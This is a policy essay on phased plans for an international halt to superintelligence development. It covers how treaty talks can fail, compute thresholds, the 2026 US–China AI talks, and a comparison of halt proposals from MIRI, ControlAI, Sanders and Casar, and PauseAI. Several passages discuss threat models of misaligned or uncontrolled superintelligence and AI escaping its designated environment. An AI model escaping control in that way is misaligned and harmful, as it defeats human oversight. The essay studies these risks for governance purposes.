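# What happens to plans for an international AI halt if the treaty talks fail

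## Phased halt plans and the ways their negotiations can fail

Superintelligence is AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. No one has built it yet, and a number of researchers and campaigners want governments to prevent anyone from doing so, at least until there is good reason to think that people could control it. Several of them doubt that the world's governments will agree on a ban in a single step, so they propose phased plans that start with national restrictions, move to an international agreement, and then set conditions for going further.

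The second phase is the hard one because no government can deliver it alone. If a country has stopped its own AI companies and the treaty talks then fail, its government must decide whether to keep holding those companies back while foreign competitors carry on. It may have to decide quickly, under pressure from the companies, the military and allies. A fallback provision is a rule, written in advance, for what participants do if the next phase does not arrive or an agreement breaks down. A provision that ends the halt when talks fail has a drawback, because it gives a rival that wants the halt to end a reason to make the talks fail. Omitting the provision does not remove that incentive, though, since rivals can guess what an unprepared government is likely to do.

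### Why the plans begin at home and still need a treaty

National measures are the quickest to adopt because a government can legislate for companies on its own territory without anyone else's consent. They also make a later treaty easier to carry out. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give each country 120 days to find every sizeable cluster of AI chips in its jurisdiction and move it to a facility open to inspection. A country with no register of chips and no agency able to inspect data centres would struggle to meet that deadline.

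The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt, sketches a fuller sequence in the *Summary* of its draft agreement. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips and research domestically and promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. Next they would negotiate verifiable limits, and other countries would join once the two had a deal.

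National measures are not enough because a country's laws apply only within its borders, while MIRI holds that superintelligence built anywhere threatens the security of every state. In its view, the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods is a catastrophe that reaches everyone. Much of the case for a treaty holds even for a reader who doubts that forecast. If a foreign government did keep control of a superintelligence, it would have a system better than any human at hacking, weapons design and strategy, and every other country would be exposed to whatever that government chose to do with it. The need for a treaty fades only for someone who expects the first builder both to keep control and to behave well, and people who expect that of their own country have a reason to race.

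States also have an incentive to race because more capable AI brings benefits well before it becomes superintelligent, and no state wants to fall behind its rivals. Under a treaty with inspections, each government could stop and know that the others had stopped too.

### The terms of a halt

A national halt is a country's own legal ban or pause on developing more capable general AI. Such a law needs a criterion that inspectors can measure, but nobody can measure in advance whether a model will turn out to be superintelligent. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* therefore presumes that any AI development that breaks the treaty's limits without authorization is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

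The main limit is a compute threshold, which caps the number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), that anyone may use to train one model. The number used is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 before starting them, and could do smaller runs without asking. MIRI uses the same figures and notes that, by 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4. The proposed cap is therefore less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

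Both drafts also require monitoring of any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. This helps enforce the 10^24 limit, because 16 H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second and would need two years of running nonstop at full speed to reach it. But the same chips could pass the 10^23 limit on further training of an existing model in about ten weeks.

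Thresholds also become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer calculations. Both drafts therefore let a technical body revise the numbers and restrict some kinds of research outright. A national halt that spends years waiting for a treaty has the same problem, and it offers less protection each year unless someone keeps lowering its threshold.

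Halt plans still allow tool AI below the limits. Tool AI does only particular tasks, under human direction. MIRI's examples include medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for artificial intelligence in general. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported a White House announcement that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had both agreed to the term. A "super intelligence dialogue" between the two governments is therefore a dialogue about AI, and the name doesn't indicate whether it covers a ban on superintelligence in the sense above.

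### Four kinds of failure

The talks may never start, because a government can decline to discuss limits without rejecting a treaty. The United States has asked the G20, the forum of major economies, not to govern AI, according to Stan. A country that had adopted a national halt hoping the United States would join would now be waiting for a partner that has not said it wants to negotiate. That country can address this in its own law by setting a date by which negotiations must have opened. The law can also tie the halt to a reciprocity condition, under which the halt begins, continues or ends according to what named other countries do, or to a sunset clause, under which it ends on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it.

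Talks can also start and then stall. Soviet negotiators ended a round of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) talks in December 1983 without agreeing on a date for the next one, and the two sides did not meet again until March 1985. During such a gap, a halt depends on the hope that the other side will return. Participants need both an agreed test for whether talks have stalled and an interim arrangement, such as slower, supervised development.

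A third possibility is a treaty that some of the necessary countries refuse to join. Membership of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is nearly universal, with 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and all three acquired nuclear weapons. The world has lived with that result, but the annotations to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* treat the equivalent for AI as intolerable, comparing a single superintelligence in a non-signatory's hands to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

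Fewer than 191 countries must sign. They include those whose developers are near the frontier, which is why MIRI's agreement begins with the United States and China. They also include those that control the supply of hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the machines TSMC uses come only from ASML in the Netherlands. An agreement meant to survive partial membership should name the countries that must join before it takes effect and specify how members treat a non-party, for instance by refusing to sell it chips.

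Finally, an agreement already in force can collapse because a member cheats or leaves. North Korea was a party to the NPT, left it and built nuclear weapons. A halt agreement therefore needs a notice period between a member announcing its withdrawal and being free of the agreement, which MIRI's draft sets at twelve months. It also needs a rule on whether the remaining members keep their own halts. A country that leaves after some years keeps its engineers and perhaps its chips, so the others may have less time to respond than they had before the treaty existed.

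These remedies are not interchangeable. A sunset clause suits talks that never open, but if talks are slow but making progress, it could end the halt a few months before signature. The government would then lose the strongest evidence it can offer of its commitment. A law that provides only for what happens "if negotiations fail" leaves officials to work out which of the four failures they face while companies lobby for the answer that lets them resume work.

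### Telling a stalled negotiation from a slow one

The history of arms control gives little reason to expect a quick agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START intermittently for nine years before signing it in 1991, and it entered into force three years later. An AI treaty would also have to create a new international body. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed for more than a decade before the NPT gave it new duties, while no comparable body exists for AI.

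Arms control talks have sometimes moved faster. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text of the Limited Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks. Talks on a complete ban had failed for years, and the negotiators reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which had divided them over inspections. An AI halt could not leave out inspections in the same way, because both drafts depend on inspectors entering data centres and checking what the chips are doing. This is the kind of provision that took longest in the nuclear talks. MIRI responds to doubts about political will by arguing that it can appear suddenly after a crisis or a near miss. That may be so, but a crisis would speed up the decision to negotiate more than the design of inspections.

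The time negotiators have depends on whose forecast is right. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Such AI could do much of the work of building superintelligence, even if it were not superintelligent itself. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate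 of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

At START's pace, talks that opened in January 2027 would take nine years to produce a signature, at the start of 2036, and another three to bring the treaty into force, around 2039. That is more than a decade after the AI Futures Project's forecast date, nine years after Patel's, and about a year before Erdil's median. A halt by the leading country might lengthen the shorter timelines, since the AI Futures Project's forecast is explicitly based on there being no large deliberate slowdown, and gaining time to negotiate is one of the main reasons to begin with national measures. But the halt would have to delay those timelines by at least nine years for a treaty negotiated at START's pace to take effect in time.

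The AI Futures Project's forecast also changed a lot in one revision. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of such AI arriving before 2029. That is a reason not to write any forecaster's date into a statute as the point when talks count as failed. It is better to check often whether the negotiation is progressing, and a few signs of this are visible to outsiders.

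The most informative sign of whether talks can produce an agreement is whether governments have given their negotiators a mandate to agree on limits to AI development. Governments usually announce such mandates. Without one, negotiators have no authority to conclude anything, however often they meet.

The next sign is the state of the treaty draft. When talks are progressing, negotiators work from a joint draft with the disputed passages marked, and the number of those passages falls from one round to the next. If there is no joint draft after several rounds, or the same passages stay in dispute, the talks have stalled, even if both sides call them constructive. This sign is harder for outsiders to see because governments often keep drafts secret, so a national halt law could require negotiators to report on the draft to legislators in confidence.

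Missed dates are the easiest sign that talks have stalled to spot, but also the weakest. Judged by dates alone, the START talks would have seemed dead in 1984, yet the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1991. One postponed meeting means little, but two in a row with no new date are a much stronger sign. If engineers from both sides are still testing ways to verify limits while their political superiors quarrel, the talks are probably slow rather than stalled.

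How often to hold reviews again depends on the forecast. On the AI Futures Project's timeline, a gap as long as the fifteen-month one in the START talks would use up all the available time. A review every three or four months seems about right for a government that takes the short forecasts seriously. On Erdil's median forecast, a yearly review would be enough.

### The US–China talks of 2026

In their 2026 AI talks, neither the United States nor China proposed a halt or offered to limit its own development. The talks are still the best available test of the signs, because MIRI's plan first needs the agreement of these two countries.

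The United States and China agreed to launch the current round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that some people had likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it.

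The White House said the purpose of the dialogue was "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and the Chinese State Council used nearly the same words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). A mandate to exchange views gives negotiators no agreement to conclude. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, then wrote that such dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Trump had told reporters at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

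Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States expected to exchange practices with China for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the arrangement included no commitment to slow AI development. The same day, reporters asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio whether the two countries had held serious discussions on guardrails since the September summit. Rubio answered that there had been conversations at a technical level, "but we don't have anything to announce on it", and called the matter a work in progress, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

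There is also no joint text on limits. Each government published its own summary of the September agreement. The summaries use different names for the technology, and the White House promised the next exchange "by" November while the State Council promised it "in" November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that China's public summary left out the specific topics Bessent had listed. The incident channel was the most concrete product of the year, but neither side had made public who would staff it, what counted as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that without shared criteria one government could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

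It is unclear whether the two governments missed the exchange due in November. By 17 November they had announced no separate date for it, according to EconoTimes. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), published by China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes Xi on guarding against AI's security risks and keeping it under human control. It also reports Trump's call for more cooperation on "super intelligence", but does not mention a session of the dialogue. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

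Reports of what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen give little detail and are hard to reconcile. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, says Bessent told CNBC that both sides accepted that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) wrote a week later, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how this would work. A brief item from an aggregator, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), describes an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't say what they would restrict. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting. A rule requiring human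 involvement in military decisions would still leave companies free to train whatever models they liked.

As negotiations over a halt, then, these talks belong with those that never start, not with those that stall. A more hopeful reading is that they are an early step towards a halt. An incident channel resembles the secure communications in the second stage of MIRI's sequence, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with small exchanges of technical information, although distrust could hold it back. The next Trump–Xi summit, which AsiaOne places in mid-December at the G20 meeting in Miami, will help show which reading is right. If the hopeful one is, a mandate to discuss advance notice of large training runs, or limits on them, should appear there or soon after. Another statement in favour of human control would mean no progress since September.

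The episode also shows that a law keeping a national halt in force while talks continue has to specify that the talks are about limits on AI development. If the law had required only that the government be "in talks with China on AI safety", its condition would have been met for much of 2026, even though no one was discussing such limits.

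## What published halt plans say about a failed treaty

If treaty talks fail, a country's position could depend greatly on which halt plan it followed. Several campaigners and legislators want a national halt first and a treaty afterwards. Under their plans, failed talks would leave the country in an unreciprocated halt, holding back its own developers while at least one capable rival carries on. Under MIRI's staged plan, nobody stops until the agreement takes effect, so failed talks would leave every country still developing AI. MIRI has written far more about states that cheat on a treaty or refuse to join it than about a treaty that nobody signs.

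### Plans that begin with a national ban

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (September 2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a US ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. They also propose pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules for reviewing models. Their summary of the bill gives the ban no end date and doesn't make either restriction depend on what other countries do. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. If the agreements never came, the ban would stay in force until Congress repealed it.

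Once the pause ended, the new agency's rules would determine how close to the ban companies could go, and a government worried about a foreign rival might loosen those rules without a vote in Congress. The bill's definition of superintelligence would limit how far it could loosen them. The definition covers any AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any AI that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a lower bar than being substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, and lawyers could argue over whether some existing models already meet it. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them.

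ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wants many countries to pass such laws. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. In Phase 0, countries immediately adopt laws and create institutions meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, they build international institutions to keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry between countries. In Phase 2, once the danger is contained, scientists work out how to measure intelligence and build powerful AI that stays under human control.

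ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes the national laws in more detail. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training. Data centres would need a licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, roughly the full speed of 100 H100s. A data centre just below that threshold would take more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would forbid superintelligent AI, AI that improves other AI, and AI that can escape its designated environment, regardless of how much computing was used. It could withdraw licences, delete systems and prosecute developers. The rules have no reciprocity condition or sunset clause, so the failure of a treaty would not change them.

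The 20 years in *A Narrow Path* are a design target, not an expiry date. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI's founder called the number a "forcing function" because the planners had to ask whether their measures would hold that long. They expected superintelligence within three to 15 years, so they chose a period longer than their latest estimate. Miotti also said that Phase 1 is there so that the national measures in Phase 0 do not "collapse under competition and pressure". This implies that Phase 0 might not survive alone, but the plan's executive summary gives no estimate of how long it would last without Phase 1.

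Phase 0 also needs international cooperation, because the promise that nobody will build superintelligence requires laws in every country with capable developers. If China passed no such law, the plan would fail in Phase 0, before any international institutions existed to respond.

Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, proposes the same order for the United States: ban superintelligence at home, then adopt a policy of preventing it abroad, then seek an agreement with verification. Members of the agreement would respond to an outsider's attempt to build superintelligence with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. Miotti admits that Washington has little appetite for international cooperation, but replies that people were just as doubtful about nuclear non-proliferation. The essay does not say what the United States should do with its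 ban if no agreement comes, but it does give a reason to keep it. Miotti holds that no country has an interest in anyone building superintelligence, including itself. If that is right, a rival's continued development gives the United States no reason to resume its own.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) is more open about the limits of acting alone. It wants individual countries, above all the United States, to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 immediately. But the group accepts in the same proposal that countries and companies will not risk their competitive advantage with a long pause unless others pause too, and it repeats the point in a later version (PauseAI, 2026). This is a partial fallback provision, because it implies that a national pause should end at some point if there is still no treaty, but PauseAI does not specify when it should end or who would decide.

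PauseAI also wants every member of the United Nations to sign, which is a very demanding test for success. The NPT still doesn't meet it, because four nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty more than fifty years after it entered into force. A government that used PauseAI's test would almost certainly have to conclude that talks had failed, even if the United States, China and every maker of AI chips had signed.

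### How ControlAI's plan would fare in China

According to Longterm Wiki, Apart Research ran a policy sprint, a short research contest, in which participants looked for weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. China's political system exposes several. The plan's Phase 0 relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians, but Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and the state. Local officials gain from growth and investment in their regions, so they may protect a successful AI company from inspection. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions to protect their industries, and this changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors.

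A halt could fail in the same way. The law would still be in force, but a company would have broken it without Beijing or any foreign government knowing. A fallback provision that takes effect only when talks collapse or a member withdraws would not help in that case. China's civil nuclear industry is a better model because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work there alongside Chinese agencies, so other countries do not have to rely on those agencies being independent.

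China's incentives may also change over time. While it needs foreign chips and chipmaking machines, it could lose access to them by breaking a treaty. That threat will be much weaker if China learns to make competitive chips at home. The United States already has less to fear from such a threat, and it is at least as likely as China to refuse or leave a treaty. *A Narrow Path* addresses defecting states in Phase 1, once a treaty system exists. The inducements to cooperate would be more useful in Phase 0, when governments are deciding whether to pass the national laws.

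### MIRI's six stages

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the full text of MIRI's draft agreement. An appendix describes six stages by which the world might reach it, which they call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation":

1. The American and Chinese heads of state issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, and their governments start tracking chips and research and pay for work on verification.
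2. Alongside the secure channels and notices of training runs, each country gives the other a confidential yearly report on its most consequential AI systems. The reports cover each system's purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centres, but leave out model weights and algorithms.
3. The two governments lead negotiations on the limits themselves, including the ban on large training runs, the transfer of chips to monitored sites and the restrictions on research. They also test ways of checking what chips are doing.
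4. The agreement takes effect.
5. The world works on the problems it must solve before anyone can safely build superintelligence. These include alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, as well as misuse, economic disruption and concentration of power.
6. The world applies the solutions and builds superintelligence safely.

Scher and colleagues do not say what either government should do if one stage fails to lead to the next, but the order of the stages limits the damage. The ban on large training runs begins only in the fourth stage, so if the talks collapsed in the third, neither government would have to decide whether to keep up a halt the other had not joined. Both would keep their chip registers, secure channels and some tested inspection methods, which would help a second attempt. Each would also know more about where the other's data centres are, which would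 be useful to a government planning sabotage.

The drawback is that development continues during the talks. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train when talks open would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later, which is below the 10^24 cap the negotiators would be discussing. Scher and colleagues warn that waiting makes an agreement harder to verify, and they list preparatory steps governments could take today.

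*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, avoids part of this problem by putting the national decisions before the agreement. Aguirre first posted it in 2023 under the title "Close the Gates" and rewrote it completely in March 2025. He thinks at least China and the United States must each decide independently not to build superintelligence, and then make an agreement. An international agency would settle limits on computing with the signatories, and those limits would become law in each country.

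A failed treaty would do less harm in that case, because each government would already have its own reason to hold back. But starting would be hard, because the leaders of two rival powers must separately reach the same conclusion. Aguirre also proposes strict liability for developers of highly general, capable and autonomous AI, who would have to pay for harm it caused even if nobody could prove negligence. National courts could apply that rule with or without a treaty.

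### What MIRI says about failure after signature

MIRI says much more about what could go wrong once an agreement is in force. Scher and colleagues write that there are "numerous reasons the agreement might fail" and name two main threats: countries outside it and secret state-backed projects in member countries. They add that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves, but they do not say how leaders should choose. Their draft agreement requires a withdrawing state to give up its large chip clusters and allows protective actions, from sanctions to force, against any country that tries to build superintelligence.

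MIRI also argues, in a post on partial adoption, that its agreement could work even if some countries didn't join. Members would control the supply of advanced chips, and the chips that outsiders already own would wear out or become obsolete. Members would bar their citizens and companies from helping with banned research abroad. If outsiders made an unexpected advance, the members' technical body could immediately tighten the computing limits, and the change would last 30 days unless the agreement's governing council objected.

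This argument assumes that the United States and China have both joined. In the same post, MIRI judges a halt by the leading country alone "most likely insufficient", because the country in second place would catch up and carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint US–China pause without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. The agreement therefore provides for a small or medium-sized power staying out, but not for China or the United States doing so, which is the more likely problem judging by the 2026 talks. MIRI also concedes in the post that members who discover a secret project and doubt they can stop it may abandon the agreement and join the race.

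Without a treaty, MIRI expects that states which come to see superintelligence as a threat to their survival may attack others that are trying to build it. It presents the agreement as a way to avoid such a war. A government could read this as a reason to sign, but it doesn't help a country that has already stopped its own developers decide what to do while it waits.

### Plans that allow for weak cooperation

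Some plans depend less on a treaty lasting. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* sets out a strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across cognitive tasks. An international organization would gather most of the world's frontier computing into a few secure facilities and supervise development there. It would start with streamlined decision-making modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the European Union.

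The organization could halt dangerous work by cutting off access to its chips and models. States would keep their own means of halting such work, ranging from collective off-switches to intervention by a single state in extreme cases. This arrangement is meant to stop the organization, or anyone else, from gaining too much power. It would also help if cooperation broke down, because members could still act if the organization were deadlocked. The report makes recommendations for slow or failed cooperation as well.

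States would have to agree to install collective off-switches before anyone could use them. If the talks failed before then, a worried government's main remaining option would be to intervene alone, which carries the greatest risk of war.

Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, describes a US–China deal in which each side's auditors inspect the other's data centres and chip factories. Each country could be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips were at sites it could audit. As one critic reads the plan, the planners expect the slowdown to break down eventually and the arms race to resume, so they judge the slowdown by how far alignment research can get ahead of AI capabilities before then.

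By that standard, a treaty that held for five years and then collapsed could still have been worth signing. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They want a halt that could last for decades, but they accept that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk, though it might be too short. The disagreement matters for fallback provisions because a government that expects its treaty to end has a strong reason to plan for that.

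### Four plans compared

The table compares the terms of four proposals. Those from ControlAI, Sanders and Casar, and Scher and colleagues have no separate rule for failed talks, so their entries for that case give what would follow from their other terms.

| | ControlAI | Sanders and Casar | PauseAI | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First national step | Licences for large training runs; ban on superintelligence | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI | Pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Tracking of chips and research |
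| What starts it | National law | Act of Congress | National decision, taken now | Joint US–China declaration |
| If there is no treaty | National law stays in force | Ban stays in force | Pause cannot last long, but has no set limit | No halt begins |
| End date | None | None for the ban; pause ends when the regulator has rules | None; pause lasts until developers can guarantee safety | None |
| Exit | Repeal | Repeal | Not specified | Twelve months' notice |
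| Enforcement | Loss of licence, deletion of systems, prosecution | Prison; "corporate death penalty" | International agency approves and checks training runs | Inspections, sanctions, force as a last resort |

None of the four plans has a fixed end date. If talks failed under ControlAI's rules or the Sanders–Casar bill, the halt would continue by default, and a government that wanted to end it would have to persuade a legislature to vote for that. This protects the halt from a sudden change of policy, but it also means legislators would have to decide what to do next when companies and the military were pressing hardest for an answer.

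### Oversight or choice

The missing provisions may well be an oversight, or at least a result of imagining governments that are already alarmed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they wrote it so that a text would be ready if that changed. Someone who starts from that scenario will naturally spend more time on inspections than on talks that fail. The level of detail fits this explanation, since they specify which chip clusters inspectors should have found by day 1, day 10, day 100 and the second year of the agreement, but put no dates or conditions on the steps that lead up to it.

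The legislators, Sanders and Casar, may have seen no need to settle in advance what Congress should do if diplomacy fails, because Congress can amend its own laws.

The omission may be deliberate. Miotti calls an international prohibition "the only solution", and Scher and colleagues say the only acceptable one is to prevent superintelligence until the catastrophic risks are under control. If they also published a second-best option, a government that found the treaty too difficult could adopt it and claim to have dealt with the problem. A provision for resuming development would be even worse in their view, because it would treat development they expect to end in catastrophe as tolerable.

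MIRI discusses secret projects, withdrawal and even military force, so it does not avoid the subject of failure in general. That seems to count against it having deliberately left out a plan for failed talks, but the choice could also be strategic. Publishing a penalty for leaving a treaty discourages countries from leaving, whereas publishing a plan for failed talks could make failure easier to accept. I lean towards oversight in MIRI's case because of the label "hypothetical scenario", since writers have little reason to hide the weak points of a path they do not recommend. Oversight is harder to believe in PauseAI's case, because it has repeatedly noted that countries will not pause alone for long, without saying what should follow from that.

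### Whether to publish a fallback

NATO published a fallback of this kind in December 1979. It offered the Soviet Union talks on medium-range nuclear missiles and announced that it would station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 unless the talks made them unnecessary. This gave opponents of the missiles four years to organize. Huge protests followed, which the Soviet government encouraged, and Soviet negotiators walked out when the first missiles arrived in November 1983. The same quarrel caused the long gap in the START talks. But the missiles also gave NATO something to trade, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated this whole class of missile on both sides.

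The threat was useful because the Soviet Union wanted to keep those missiles out of Europe. A threat to resume AI development would work similarly on a rival that would rather see both countries stop than both race. It would not work on a rival that expected to win the race or did not believe the threat.

A government's intentions therefore affect whether it should publish its plan. If it would keep its halt whatever happened, it gains from a rival's uncertainty, because a rival sure of the halt could develop AI without fear of competition. If it would resume development, it usually gains by announcing this early, while the rival can still change course.

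There are also domestic arguments for and against publishing a fallback. Companies can lobby to have the talks declared a failure as soon as the rules allow. Legislators who dislike both a race and a permanent ban may settle for the fallback as a compromise, which would reduce support for the treaty. But a legislature may refuse to pass a halt at all if nobody can say how long the country might have to maintain it alone. PauseAI's assumption about competitive advantage suggests that this objection will come up early. A written time limit would answer it and give officials time to prepare for when the limit is reached.

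The case for not saying what happens if the talks fail is strongest for a campaign group, which has no halt to run and needs people to care about the treaty. It is much weaker for a government whose developers have already stopped. Its companies will want to know whether to keep their research teams, and its allies whether to pass similar laws. Without an answer, they will act on guesses, and some of the results, such as researchers moving abroad, would be hard to reverse.

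## Whether a national halt is rational when rivals continue

If treaty talks fail, a government that has already stopped its own AI developers must judge whether the halt still serves the country. Many people think it plainly does not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a moratorium in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

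The argument against halting alone has four premises:

1. The rival will continue.
2. The rival will overtake the country that has stopped.
3. The rival's success would be worse for that country than success at home.
4. The halt buys nothing that makes up for this.

A government that accepts all four claims should end its halt. But each claim is open to objection, and people who disagree about whether a country should halt alone often disagree about only one or two of them.

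### Objections to each premise, and the replies

If one country halts, its rival might stop too, because part of the rival's haste comes from fear of losing, and it has less to fear once its main competitor has stopped. If the rival's leaders also think superintelligence is dangerous, they may welcome the chance to slow down. But they would still want the profits and military advantages of more capable AI, and leaders who think the danger is small will see a chance to win. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by how hostile the two are, so any country that slows down alone becomes less secure. The formula has no term for catastrophe, because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a later one. Governments may well think this way, but it is a poor guide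 to their interests if superintelligence could arrive within a few years.

Overtaking the United States may be harder than it looks if a rival has been copying American models. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) discusses R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that matched OpenAI's o1. OpenAI said DeepSeek had made R1 by imitating one of OpenAI's own models. If so, it was unclear whether Chinese companies could have built such a model from scratch, and an American halt would have slowed them too. MIRI's estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months may therefore be too short, but a halt meant to last for decades would almost certainly outlast any lead.

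Whether the rival's success would be worse depends partly on whether anyone can control the result. A misaligned superintelligence would be as bad for the country that built it as for everyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that even a controlled one would be dangerous at home, because the people in charge of it would have more power than democratic checks could contain. The opposing worry is that the rival would be less careful. A 2023 essay in TIME described this as the fear that if a safer laboratory pauses, the future may be in the hands of a more reckless one.

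A halt could also give a country time to negotiate a treaty or research safe methods. Critics reply that a country that stops for a year, fails to get a treaty and starts again will be in a closer race than before, with less room for caution.

### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and harmony

People who say the race cannot be stopped often call it a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by continuing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if they both stopped than if they both continued. An agreement to stop is unstable because each side gains by breaking it.

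In a stag hunt, each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to continue if the other continues. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for rabbits if they can't rely on each other. In this situation, an agreement is stable once each side is confident that the other will keep it.

In another game, called harmony, each side does better by stopping even if the other continues. A country that knew it was in this game would not need a treaty to justify halting.

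*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, calculates when the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and the payoff is zero. If one side builds it alone, that side either wins or loses control, which the post calls doom. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom exceeds 1/(1 + k), because building alone is then worse on average than neither side building. That threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

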